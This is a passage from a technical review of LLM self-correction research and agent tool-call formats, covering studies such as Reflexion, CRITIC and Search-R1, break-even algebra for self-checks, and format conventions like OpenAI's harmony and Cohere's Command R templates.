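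For programming, the model wrote up to six of its own tests, and the harness ran them. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The results differed because the model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submitted any program that passed, so it did not correct these errors.

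Shinn and colleagues also took the method apart on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Written lessons, no tests | 52% |
| Tests, no written lessons | 60% |
| Tests and written lessons | 68% |

Each eight-point difference represents only four problems, so the ranking is tentative. But it is consistent with the Self-Refine result on maths, because without tests the model could not identify which programs were already correct, and it introduced errors into some of them.

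For HotpotQA questions, the Evaluator compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. This use of the reference answers became the centre of a dispute. With this method, a GPT-4 ReAct agent went from 39 to 51 correct answers out of 100.

### CRITIC: criticism informed by tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model tools for reviewing its work. After drafting an answer to a factual question, the model writes Google queries about the draft and reads short extracts from the search results. It then criticises the draft's plausibility and truthfulness and writes a corrected answer, for up to three rounds. For maths problems, the model writes a Python program, and the review prompt includes the error message or the number the program produced.

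When ChatGPT used a search engine to review its answers to three sets of factual questions, its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose by 7.7 points. Without the search engine, the same review prompt added 2.3 points for ChatGPT and nothing for the older text-davinci-003. Part of the larger gain came from access to the web, which the first draft lacked. A fairer comparison starts with answers from a ReAct agent that had already searched. Reviewing those answers added an average of 6.4 points for ChatGPT, though none on HotpotQA.

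The maths results are more mixed. SVAMP contains short word problems, and TabMWP contains questions about tables. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | No review | Review without program results | Review with program results | Review of wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
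| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 95.0 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that feedback from tools is crucial, and their results on factual questions support this. On maths, however, ChatGPT gained an average of 7.0 points with the program results and 5.5 without them, so most of the gain came from the model's own criticism. Running a program shows whether it crashed or what number it printed, but not whether it solved the right problem.

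### Gains that relied on the answer key

The last column of that table shows results when Gou and colleagues let the model revise only answers they already knew were wrong, a setting they call "oracle". On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 gains 7.0 points in this setting instead of losing 3.3. A deployed agent has no correct answers to check against, so it cannot use this setting.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much some earlier successes depended on the answer key. They use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model reviewing its own answer without outside evidence. In their tests, which included CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model answered, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. When the test harness used the answer key, it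 stopped as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | No review | Review with the answer key | Review without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

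The answer key inflates results because it protects every right answer from revision, so the score can't fall. It also shows when an answer is wrong, which lets the model rule out that option on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the remaining options would fix a quarter of the errors after one round and half after two. Two rounds of guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing but got only 85.5%, presumably because it often stuck to its first answer.

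The size of the losses without the answer key is less certain. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions or fewer, and the wording of the review prompt affected the scores. One prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. They also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo. When they told it only to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question. No wording improved the score, but the large drops seem to come partly from leading prompts and weaker models.

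In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They attribute this to the feedback, since models could usually fix an error once reliable feedback had identified it. They make an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model asked for a list of politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Training a model on examples of feedback also worked, though this often involved more than 100,000 examples.

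### Weak first prompts and unequal budgets

A review can also look more useful than it is because the first prompt was incomplete. The clearest example is Self-Refine's task of writing a text from a list of concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all the concepts, while the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5. The first draft included 53.0% of the concepts, and the reviewed version, which took seven calls in total, included 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to use all the concepts. With that change, the first draft included 81.8% after a single call, and the review lowered the figure to 75.1%.

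A review requires extra model calls, which a developer could instead use to generate several independent answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared such a vote with a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT criticise one another. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 76.7%. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. Kamoi and colleagues note that many studies of self-correction omit this comparison. Voting is less convenient when an agent's answers are long texts or its tool calls change something, but for short answers it is the baseline that a review has to beat.

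Even with these flaws removed, self-review helped on some tasks. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers, criticise each one and then produce a final answer, with no hint about which were right. Scores rose on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 80.3% to 76.2%.

Li and colleagues then varied how many of the candidate answers were right, partly by planting wrong ones. Reflection helped when few were right but hurt once the share of right answers passed about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. They suggest sampling several answers first and skipping the review if the answers agree.

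### When a check pays

A few lines of algebra show how accurate a model can be before a given check stops paying. Five quantities matter:

- **p**: accuracy before the check
- **d**: the share of wrong answers that the check flags
- **r**: the share of flagged wrong answers that the model repairs
- **f**: the share of right answers that the check flags by mistake
- **h**: the share of flagged right answers that the model spoils

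Right answers survive unless the check flags them and the model spoils them, which leaves p(1 − fh). Wrong answers become right if the check flags them and the model repairs them, which adds (1 − p)dr. The new accuracy is therefore:

p(1 − fh) + (1 − p)dr

The change in accuracy is (1 − p)dr − pfh. It is zero when the repairs exactly balance the damage, at:

p = dr / (dr + fh)

The check helps below this level and does harm above it. With the illustrative values d = 0.5, r = 0.6, f = 0.2 and h = 0.5, the model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones.

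| Accuracy before | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 9% | 72% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The check corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, but it lowers the stronger model's accuracy from 90% to 84% because that model starts with nine right answers for every wrong one. If all tasks are equally hard, the probability of eight successes in a row (pass^8) falls from 43% to 25%.

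The same relation appears in several studies. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same four rates, while *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) treats accuracy after a review as a weighted sum of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that for a check to raise accuracy, the repair rate dr must exceed three times the damage rate fh when the model starts at 75% accuracy, and nineteen times when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a check that spoils more than about 5% of right answers therefore can't raise accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. This is part of the case for deleting routine checks from prompts for the strongest models.

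False alarms matter as much as missed errors. In the illustration, halving f to 0.1 moves the break-even point from 75% to 86%. Raising d from 0.5 to 1, so that the check catches every error, has the same effect. A check that never flags a right answer, such as a review with the answer key, has no break-even point below 100% and can't lower accuracy, though it still takes time and costs money. A reliable test suite comes close to this, and later prompts that name specific criteria for a check can be seen as an attempt to get closer through wording.

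Repeating the check doesn't remove the limit. If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side, which is 75% in this example. A model that starts at 70% rises to 72%, then 73.2%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then 80.4%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) covers the special case in which the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy then approaches 100% over repeated rounds, and external feedback brings a model nearer to this case.

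In practice the rates vary with the model, the task and the wording of the check. Reitich could not calculate them from Huang and colleagues' totals for GPT-4, which got 191 of 200 answers right before one round of review and 183 after it. The model could have spoiled as few as eight right answers, if it repaired none of the nine wrong ones, or as many as 17, if it repaired all nine.

### The defence, and retests on newer models

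The title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts that of Huang and colleagues' paper. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) summarises one defence of self-correction, which attributes the failures to how prompts are worded. On this view, neutral wording allows some self-correction, while directive wording leads the model to respond as if something is wrong. The 2025 study applied a neutral prompt only to reasoning steps with low confidence scores and found an overall improvement.

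The wording of the review instruction matters, but neutral wording may not be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 11 open-weight models five review instructions for the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The neutral instruction did the least harm and forceful instructions to switch answers did more, but on average all five lowered accuracy.

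A better argument for self-review is that it suits some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without tools or outside feedback. The task with the easiest answers to check was SAT, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. After review, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its right answers became wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, review removed about two-thirds of the errors on this task.

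The gains were smaller elsewhere, and a higher total score can hide many right answers that the review made wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%. It corrected about 12% of its wrong answers but changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. The score rose only because so few answers were right to begin with. At the same rates, it would have fallen from any starting score above 14%. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote at equal cost, so they show that a second look can help but not that it is the best use of the extra call.

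Zhang's larger retest covered 29 models. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. The table shows five of the cases. The break-even points follow from the formula and the counts that Zhang reports.

| Model and test | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even | Right after |
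|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors, but the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point. The models took different tests, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about the effect of model size. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 17.4% on grade-school problems is also very low for a model released in 2024, which suggests that something besides the reasoning was wrong with the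 first attempt.

Chen and colleagues identify one such cause. Benchmark code extracts the final answer from the model's text and marks it wrong if it can't find one. A review gives the model a second chance to write the answer in a readable form, which looks like a correction even if the reasoning hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer for models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected scores more than changes of answer did. Switching to a prompt that often made the model run out of space turned an apparent gain into an apparent loss. In a smaller test of two much larger models, scores rose by as much as 27.5 points, and none of the net gain came from questions where both answers were readable. A harness that rejects unreadable output and asks again would fix this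 failure without giving the model a chance to change readable answers.

Detecting errors may no longer be the only obstacle to self-correction. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models with a harness that indicated whether their first answer was right. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, this added 7.4 points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. The questions had four options, so guessing among the other three would fix a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1's small gain complicates the view of Kamoi and colleagues that feedback is the bottleneck.

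*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a possible reason. Calculation slips, which a model can catch by rechecking its work, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. More of DeepSeek's errors lay in how it had set up the problem. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds of review, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If this pattern is general, r falls as p rises, and a stronger model gains less from review because it has fewer errors to repair and they are harder to fix. The small gains of the Gemini Pro models on the harder tests in Stav and colleagues' study would fit this explanation, but the evidence for it is still thin.

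None of these retests gave the models tools, so they don't establish how well a check works inside an agent. The check that caught the dollar error in the invoice example compares a draft call with a lookup result already in the record. This is closer to SAT than to an exam question because the model has the evidence in front of it. When a model judges whether a plan is sound, it has no such result to compare the plan with.

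A developer can measure how many answers a check fixes and how many it breaks by running the agent on tasks with known answers and recording whether each output was right before and after the check. Reitich recommends logging this for every extra model call, and shows why the figures apply only to the set-up that produced them. In one test, a model revised 357 MBPP programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by another model to help with the revision, the revising model broke 100.

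## 2023 to 2025: From prompt wording to formats built into models and interfaces

A ReAct harness finds a tool call by searching the model's output for the ordinary word "Action", used as a label. The search fails if the model words the label differently, and it can also match text copied from a web page that contains the label by chance. Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that build models began handling the format of tool calls themselves. They gave tool specifications a separate field in their interfaces, added markers to their models' vocabularies and trained the models to use the markers.

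### A separate field for tool specifications

Since 2023, OpenAI's API has had a field where developers describe each tool as structured data. The API also returns each tool call as structured data, so the harness doesn't have to look for it in running text. The tool descriptions still end up in the prompt, but OpenAI's software writes that part instead of the developer.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a prompting guide for a 2025 model, compares the two methods on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs real faults in open-source programs and hidden tests check the repairs. The pass rate was 2% higher when OpenAI passed the tools through the API's tools field than when it pasted the same specifications into the system prompt. OpenAI attributes the gain to having trained GPT-4.1 more heavily than earlier models on tools passed through the field.

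This effect is small. The benchmark has 500 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of them, so chance alone moves the score of a single run by about two points, and OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it did. OpenAI's planning instruction for the same model had a larger effect. The better reason to use the field may be that developers no longer have to write and maintain code that extracts tool calls from text.

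### Command R: marked messages, modes in plain words

Cohere's Command R and R+, released in 2024, are an intermediate case. Cohere's *Prompting Command R and R+* gives the full prompt template. Special tokens, which are vocabulary entries used only as markers, show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the user, the system or the model. Within its messages, the model still marks each mode with plain words, as instructed in the prompt.

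The first system message contains safety rules, a description of the task, a style guide and the tools, written as Python function headers. A second system message comes after the user's question and sets out the procedure:

1. Write "Plan:" and a high-level plan that names the tools and steps.
2. Write "Action:" and a tool call in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data.
3. Read the "Observation:", which is the tool result.
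4. Write "Reflection:" and what the results have shown so far, any change to the plan, and the next step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as needed, then write "Grounded answer:" and an answer with a document number after each fact.

The reflection here is closer to a progress note than to a reflection check. The model is supposed to review its progress and adjust the plan, but not to judge whether its last call was right. The document numbers do more for answer consistency, since a reader or a program can use them to find the tool result each statement is supposed to be based on.

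Cohere's worked example shows how loosely a model can follow such a template. The user asks for the age and citizenship of the artists behind the three most streamed songs on Spotify in 2023, and supplies a data file. The model plans, then runs a few lines of Python to inspect the file. Its first reflection lists four columns, including `release_date`, but the code it writes next filters on `released_year`, which is not in the list. (Cohere abridged the tool results, so the example doesn't show how that code could have run.) The model then sends seven web searches at once, two of them identical, and answers from the results without the reflection that the template requires. The answer does state that the model found nothing on two of the artists, rather than giving made-up details.

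Cohere warns that the right special tokens can affect results significantly, and recommends its own software for filling in the template. Developers can still change the wording. In another example, Cohere changes the citation style by rewriting one sentence of the instructions.

### Search-R1: training a model on a tagged template

Reinforcement learning can train a model to follow a template habitually. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training raises the probability of outputs like those that scored well. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a search agent in *Search-R1* and published the prompt, loop and reward.

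The prompt is a single paragraph. It tells the model to reason between "think" tags whenever it gets new information, to put any search query between "search" tags, and to put the answer between "answer" tags. It contains no advice on strategy and no instruction to check anything, because Jin and colleagues wanted to see what the model would learn without such hints. The harness works as follows:

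1. The model writes until it closes a search query or an answer, or ends its text.
2. If there is a query, the harness runs it and adds the top three Wikipedia passages between "information" tags.
3. If there is an answer, the run ends.
4. If there is neither, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues from there.

Each pass counts towards a maximum. The error notice in step 4 is written in the first person, so the model continues from what looks like its own admission of a mistake.

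The reward r is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the model to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a question and y is a trajectory, including its search results. E is the average over questions and trajectories. π stands for the model's current probabilities and π₀ for those it started with. The KL term measures how much π differs from π₀, and β sets the penalty for that difference.

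The reward includes no separate term for correct tags because Jin and colleagues found that the model followed the structure well without one. An answer outside the tags would presumably have earned nothing anyway, because the code extracts the answer from between them. The reward also doesn't depend on sound evidence. A correct answer from memory scores as well as one based on a search result, so the training targets correctness rather than answer consistency.

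The table shows the average share of exact matches over seven question sets for two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. All methods that search use the same search engine and number of passages.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| One search, then an answer | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| Prompted to search repeatedly (IRCoT) | 23.9% | 18.1% |
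| Prompted to search repeatedly (Search-o1) | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| Search-R1, starting from the base model | 43.1% | 30.3% |
| Search-R1, starting from the instruction-trained model | 38.5% | 32.5% |

These small models did worse when a prompt alone told them to alternate between reasoning and searching than when they had a single mandatory search. After training, alternating became the best method. The comparison is imperfect because the two prompted methods use different templates and the table has no row for an untrained model with Search-R1's own prompt. Training also didn't always beat prompting. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 8.8% after training, while Search-o1 reached 32.0% by prompting.

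In the first 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter base model mostly learned to drop filler words. After that it learned to search more often, and its score rose with the number of searches. Instruction-tuned models started with a higher reward and improved faster, but the base models reached a similar reward by the end of training.

When Jin and colleagues calculated the adjustments, they excluded the passages that the harness had inserted into the trajectory, a step they call loss masking. Without it, the average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. A different training algorithm, GRPO, lowered the average to 35.0%, although GRPO did slightly better than the default with the instruction-trained model. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar method from the same month, also used GRPO and gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate.

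### Harmony: reasoning, tool calls and answers in separate channels

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI trained them on a format called harmony and published a guide to it the day it released them. The community post *ChatML vs Harmony* explains that ChatML, an older convention, uses special tokens only to mark message boundaries and puts reasoning and tool calls between tags inside a message. In harmony, every message from the model has a header that names a channel, and a tool call also names its recipient.

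| Channel | What the model writes there | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Reasoning | The harness keeps it while the model works and drops it in later exchanges |
| Commentary | Tool calls, and short notes on what the model is about to do | The harness runs the calls and shows the notes to the user |
| Final | The answer | The user reads it |

A model using Harmony can therefore draft a plan in the analysis channel, which is not meant for users, or write one in the commentary channel before a series of tool calls.

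OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a complete example. The system message, which in harmony carries basic settings, asks for low reasoning effort and lists the three channels. The developer's instructions go into a message of their own. They ask for a friendly tone and specify one tool, `get_current_weather`, which takes a location and an optional unit. The user wants to know the weather in San Francisco. The model's output consists of two messages:

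| Header | Content |
|---|---|
| From the assistant, analysis channel | Need to use function get_weather. |
| From the assistant, commentary channel, to `functions.get_weather`, in JSON | {"location": "San Francisco"} |

The second message ends with a special token that means "call". The harness stops the model there and runs the tool, and the model can then write its answer in the final channel.

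In the example, the developer specified `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`, a tool that doesn't exist. The call also omits the state, which the specification asks for. These may be slips by whoever prepared the document, but they illustrate how a call in the right channel can still fail the test of tool-call consistency. The channel only identifies the message as a tool call and where the harness should send it.

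Harmony keeps instructions in the prompt but gives them standard wording. The system message still includes English instructions that every message must include a channel and that calls to the developer's functions must go to the commentary channel. If a developer rewrites or omits this text, the prompt no longer matches what the model was trained on. OpenAI (2025) warns in the notes to its harmony software that the models "will not work correctly" without the format. Most developers never see the format because the software that serves the model adds it for them.

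The reasoning setting shows how training can give a few words in a prompt a large effect. The system message contains a line such as "Reasoning: low", and OpenAI trained the models to write longer chains of reasoning for "medium" and "high". On the retail part of *τ-bench*, the customer-service test, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 49.4% of tasks at low, 62.0% at medium and 67.8% at high. Changing "low" to "high" raised the success rate by 18 points, but it would presumably do far less for a model that had not been trained to respond to the setting. Higher settings did not always improve results. On the airline part, gpt-oss-20b rose from 32.0% at low to 42.6% at medium and then fell to 38.0% at high.

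The harness is partly responsible for keeping the format intact. Once the model has given a final answer, the harness should remove the reasoning behind it from the record. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has a function for this in its *harmony utils* because OpenAI's own software missed some cases in longer conversations. OpenAI's hosted models now have a related label on each message, a "phase" that is either commentary or final answer, according to *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's interface reference. With gpt-5.3-codex and later models, performance can get worse if the harness drops this label when it resends the record.

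### What strict formats cost

A fixed format makes a model's output easy for software to read, but it may interfere with the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of getting JSON, on reasoning tasks and on tasks that only require choosing from a list. It averaged results over nine wordings of each prompt. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems and, in the last column, the share of JSON outputs that a program could not read.

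| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, fields specified | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that format restrictions reduce models' ability to reason, and that unreadable output is not the main cause of the lower scores. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost about 25 points with almost no unreadable answers. It doesn't seem to hold for Claude 3 Haiku, which lost 64 points. A similar share of its outputs, 60%, were unreadable, and these may have contained good reasoning.

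Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. In another task, which was to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Results differ for a newer model, GPT-4o mini, whose figures are below. The averages are calculated from the scores that Tam and colleagues report. The third task is to work out where objects end up after a series of swaps.

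| Format | GSM8K | Last letters | Shuffled objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 94.6% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 86.8% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 87.2% | 84.7% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| JSON mode | 87.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| Strict schema | 91.7% | 86.1% | 81.8% | 86.5% |

The strict schema, the tightest of these restrictions, uses constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every next token that would break the specified format. GPT-4o mini's average score barely fell under the strict schema but fell seven points under JSON mode, which is looser, so strictness alone is a poor explanation for the drop. For OpenAI's models, JSON mode in this study meant the function-calling interface, so the model had to submit its solution to a puzzle as a tool call. This is the closest comparison here between tool calls and plain language, although the model had no real tool to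 choose and no result to read.

JSON mode often did as well as free text or better on tasks that only require choosing a category. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helps by ruling out answers that aren't on the list. A tool call contains many choices of this kind, such as picking one of three permitted currencies.

Kurt disputes the whole finding in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of the objections are easy to verify. One of the JSON prompts in the study's published data includes the words "must use the tool" but doesn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields, while the free-text prompts described the expected format in full. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against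 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects.

These margins are too small to show that constraints help. The last-letters test has 150 questions, so a four-point difference is six questions. But the results suggest that most of the loss Tam and colleagues measured for this model came from the prompts. In Kurt's version, the prompt includes an example in the right format, and the reasoning field comes before the answer field.

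Both sides' results fit a simple rule that the model should reason before it has to follow a format. Tam and colleagues also had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to JSON, and most models performed no worse. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in a single pass, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token and the software then enforces the format. Harmony uses the same order, with free text in the analysis channel followed by JSON in the tool call. A template breaks the rule if it requires a tool call as the first output from a model that doesn't reason beforehand.

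### Tool calls that never run and tags that leak

Built-in formats can fail when the model writes a tool call as ordinary text. The harness now checks for calls only in a marked place, so it treats the text as an answer and ends the run. In the invoice example, the user would get a line of code for converting pounds instead of a total.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a failure in Claude Opus 5, which normally reasons in separate, marked blocks before it acts. When developers switch this reasoning off to save money, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its text for the user. The call never runs, and no error appears. In an agent loop, the stray text also stays in the record and affects later steps. Anthropic sees this most often in work with many tool calls, such as search, but gives no rates.

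The second fault is that internal tags, including reasoning tags, appear in the visible answer. System prompt rules that tell the model not to think make this worse, and Anthropic advises developers to delete them. Perhaps the model still reasons, but does so in the answer because it has no marked place for it.

Anthropic's main remedy is to leave reasoning on and lower the effort setting. For most tasks, this gives better results than switching reasoning off, at about the same cost. For developers who must keep reasoning off, Anthropic supplies a short instruction that allows the model to write a brief sentence before a tool call, tells it to say when no tool fits instead of guessing, and forbids internal tags in its response. Forbidding internal tags in general works better than naming the reasoning tags.

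Older templates can also cause problems on Claude Opus 5, because it may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning word for word or in a fixed format. A ReAct prompt with a compulsory "Thought" line is close to such a request. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead, or reading the reasoning summary that its interface provides.

The evidence for gpt-oss comes from users, who rarely count how often a fault occurs. In the forum thread *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent that searches a user manual. It worked for questions that needed a couple of searches, but when a question needed about five or more, it at some point returned a raw harmony tool call as its final answer. In the output the developer posted, the call is in the analysis channel, where harmony's rules don't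 allow calls to a developer's own functions. The parsing software didn't recognise it there.

Other users in the thread had the same problem but disagreed about the cause. The first developer blamed LangChain, the library that ran the agent, and another blamed the model. Both may be partly right, since the model used the wrong channel and the software had no way to recover. As a workaround, one developer added code that looks for a harmony call in the text and turns it into a proper tool call. Another stopped using the tools field, described the tools in the prompt and asked for JSON, which is roughly how developers worked before the field existed.

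Some faults lay entirely in the software. In a thread titled *Function calling doesn't work*, a user reports that tool calls with gpt-oss-120b worked through one of vLLM's two interfaces but not the other. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, users compared the published template with OpenAI's guide and found several mismatches. The template labelled any text before a tool call as hidden reasoning, so a note the model had written for the user came back as private analysis in the next pass. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the guide was wrong about one of the end markers. One user also noticed that the default settings left the "call" token off the list of tokens that stop the model, so it kept writing after its tool call and went "off the rails". The ReAct code of 2022 had avoided this problem by cutting the output off at the next observation.

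## 2025: Measured gains from telling agents to plan and reflect between tool calls

A built-in format lets the harness find a tool call, but it doesn't determine whether the model thinks before making one. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published scores for agents with and without instructions to plan and reflect between calls. The models they tested suited the comparison because GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning step and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before acting only if the developer turned on a separate mode.

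### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

In its guide to GPT-4.1, from April 2025, OpenAI recommends three reminders for agent prompts, the last of them optional:

1. Keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, and stop only when sure that the problem is solved.
2. When unsure what a file contains, use the tools to read it, and do not guess.
3. Plan extensively before each tool call and reflect extensively on the result of the previous one, instead of making a string of calls with nothing in between.

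The first reminder matters because most harnesses treat an output with no tool call as the final answer. A model that responds like a chatbot may describe a repair without making it, then stop as if waiting for approval. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in open-source programs, nobody replies, so the run fails. OpenAI's longer prompt for the benchmark addresses this by requiring the model to make any tool call it announces. Code could also handle some of these cases, as it does in Search-R1's harness.

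The third reminder brings back ReAct's "thought" as ordinary text. In OpenAI's sample run, the user reports a bug with the single misspelt word "Typerror". In one output, the model writes that it needs the exact error message and the file it came from, plans to look through the tests and logs, and calls a tool to list the folder's contents.

For its best score on the benchmark, OpenAI used a system prompt of several pages. It repeats the planning reminder word for word and adds an eight-step workflow:

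1. Read the report of the fault and think about what the repair requires.
2. Explore the code and gather context.
3. Write a step-by-step plan.
4. Make small changes that can be tested.
5. Debug as needed.
6. Run the tests after each change.
7. Repeat until the root cause is gone and all tests pass.
8. Think again about the original intent, write more tests, and remember that hidden tests must pass as well.

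In the later steps, the model runs its code and reads the results, so it has external feedback, unlike in the 2023 self-reviews that used only the model's own judgement. The prompt describes too little testing as the "NUMBER ONE failure mode" on such tasks. The model also needs to read results carefully because this harness's command for editing files always prints "Done!", even when the edit has failed. The tool's description warns the model to look for errors printed above that line. If the harness returned a proper error, this part of the reflection would be unnecessary.

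### How much the GPT-4.1 figures can support

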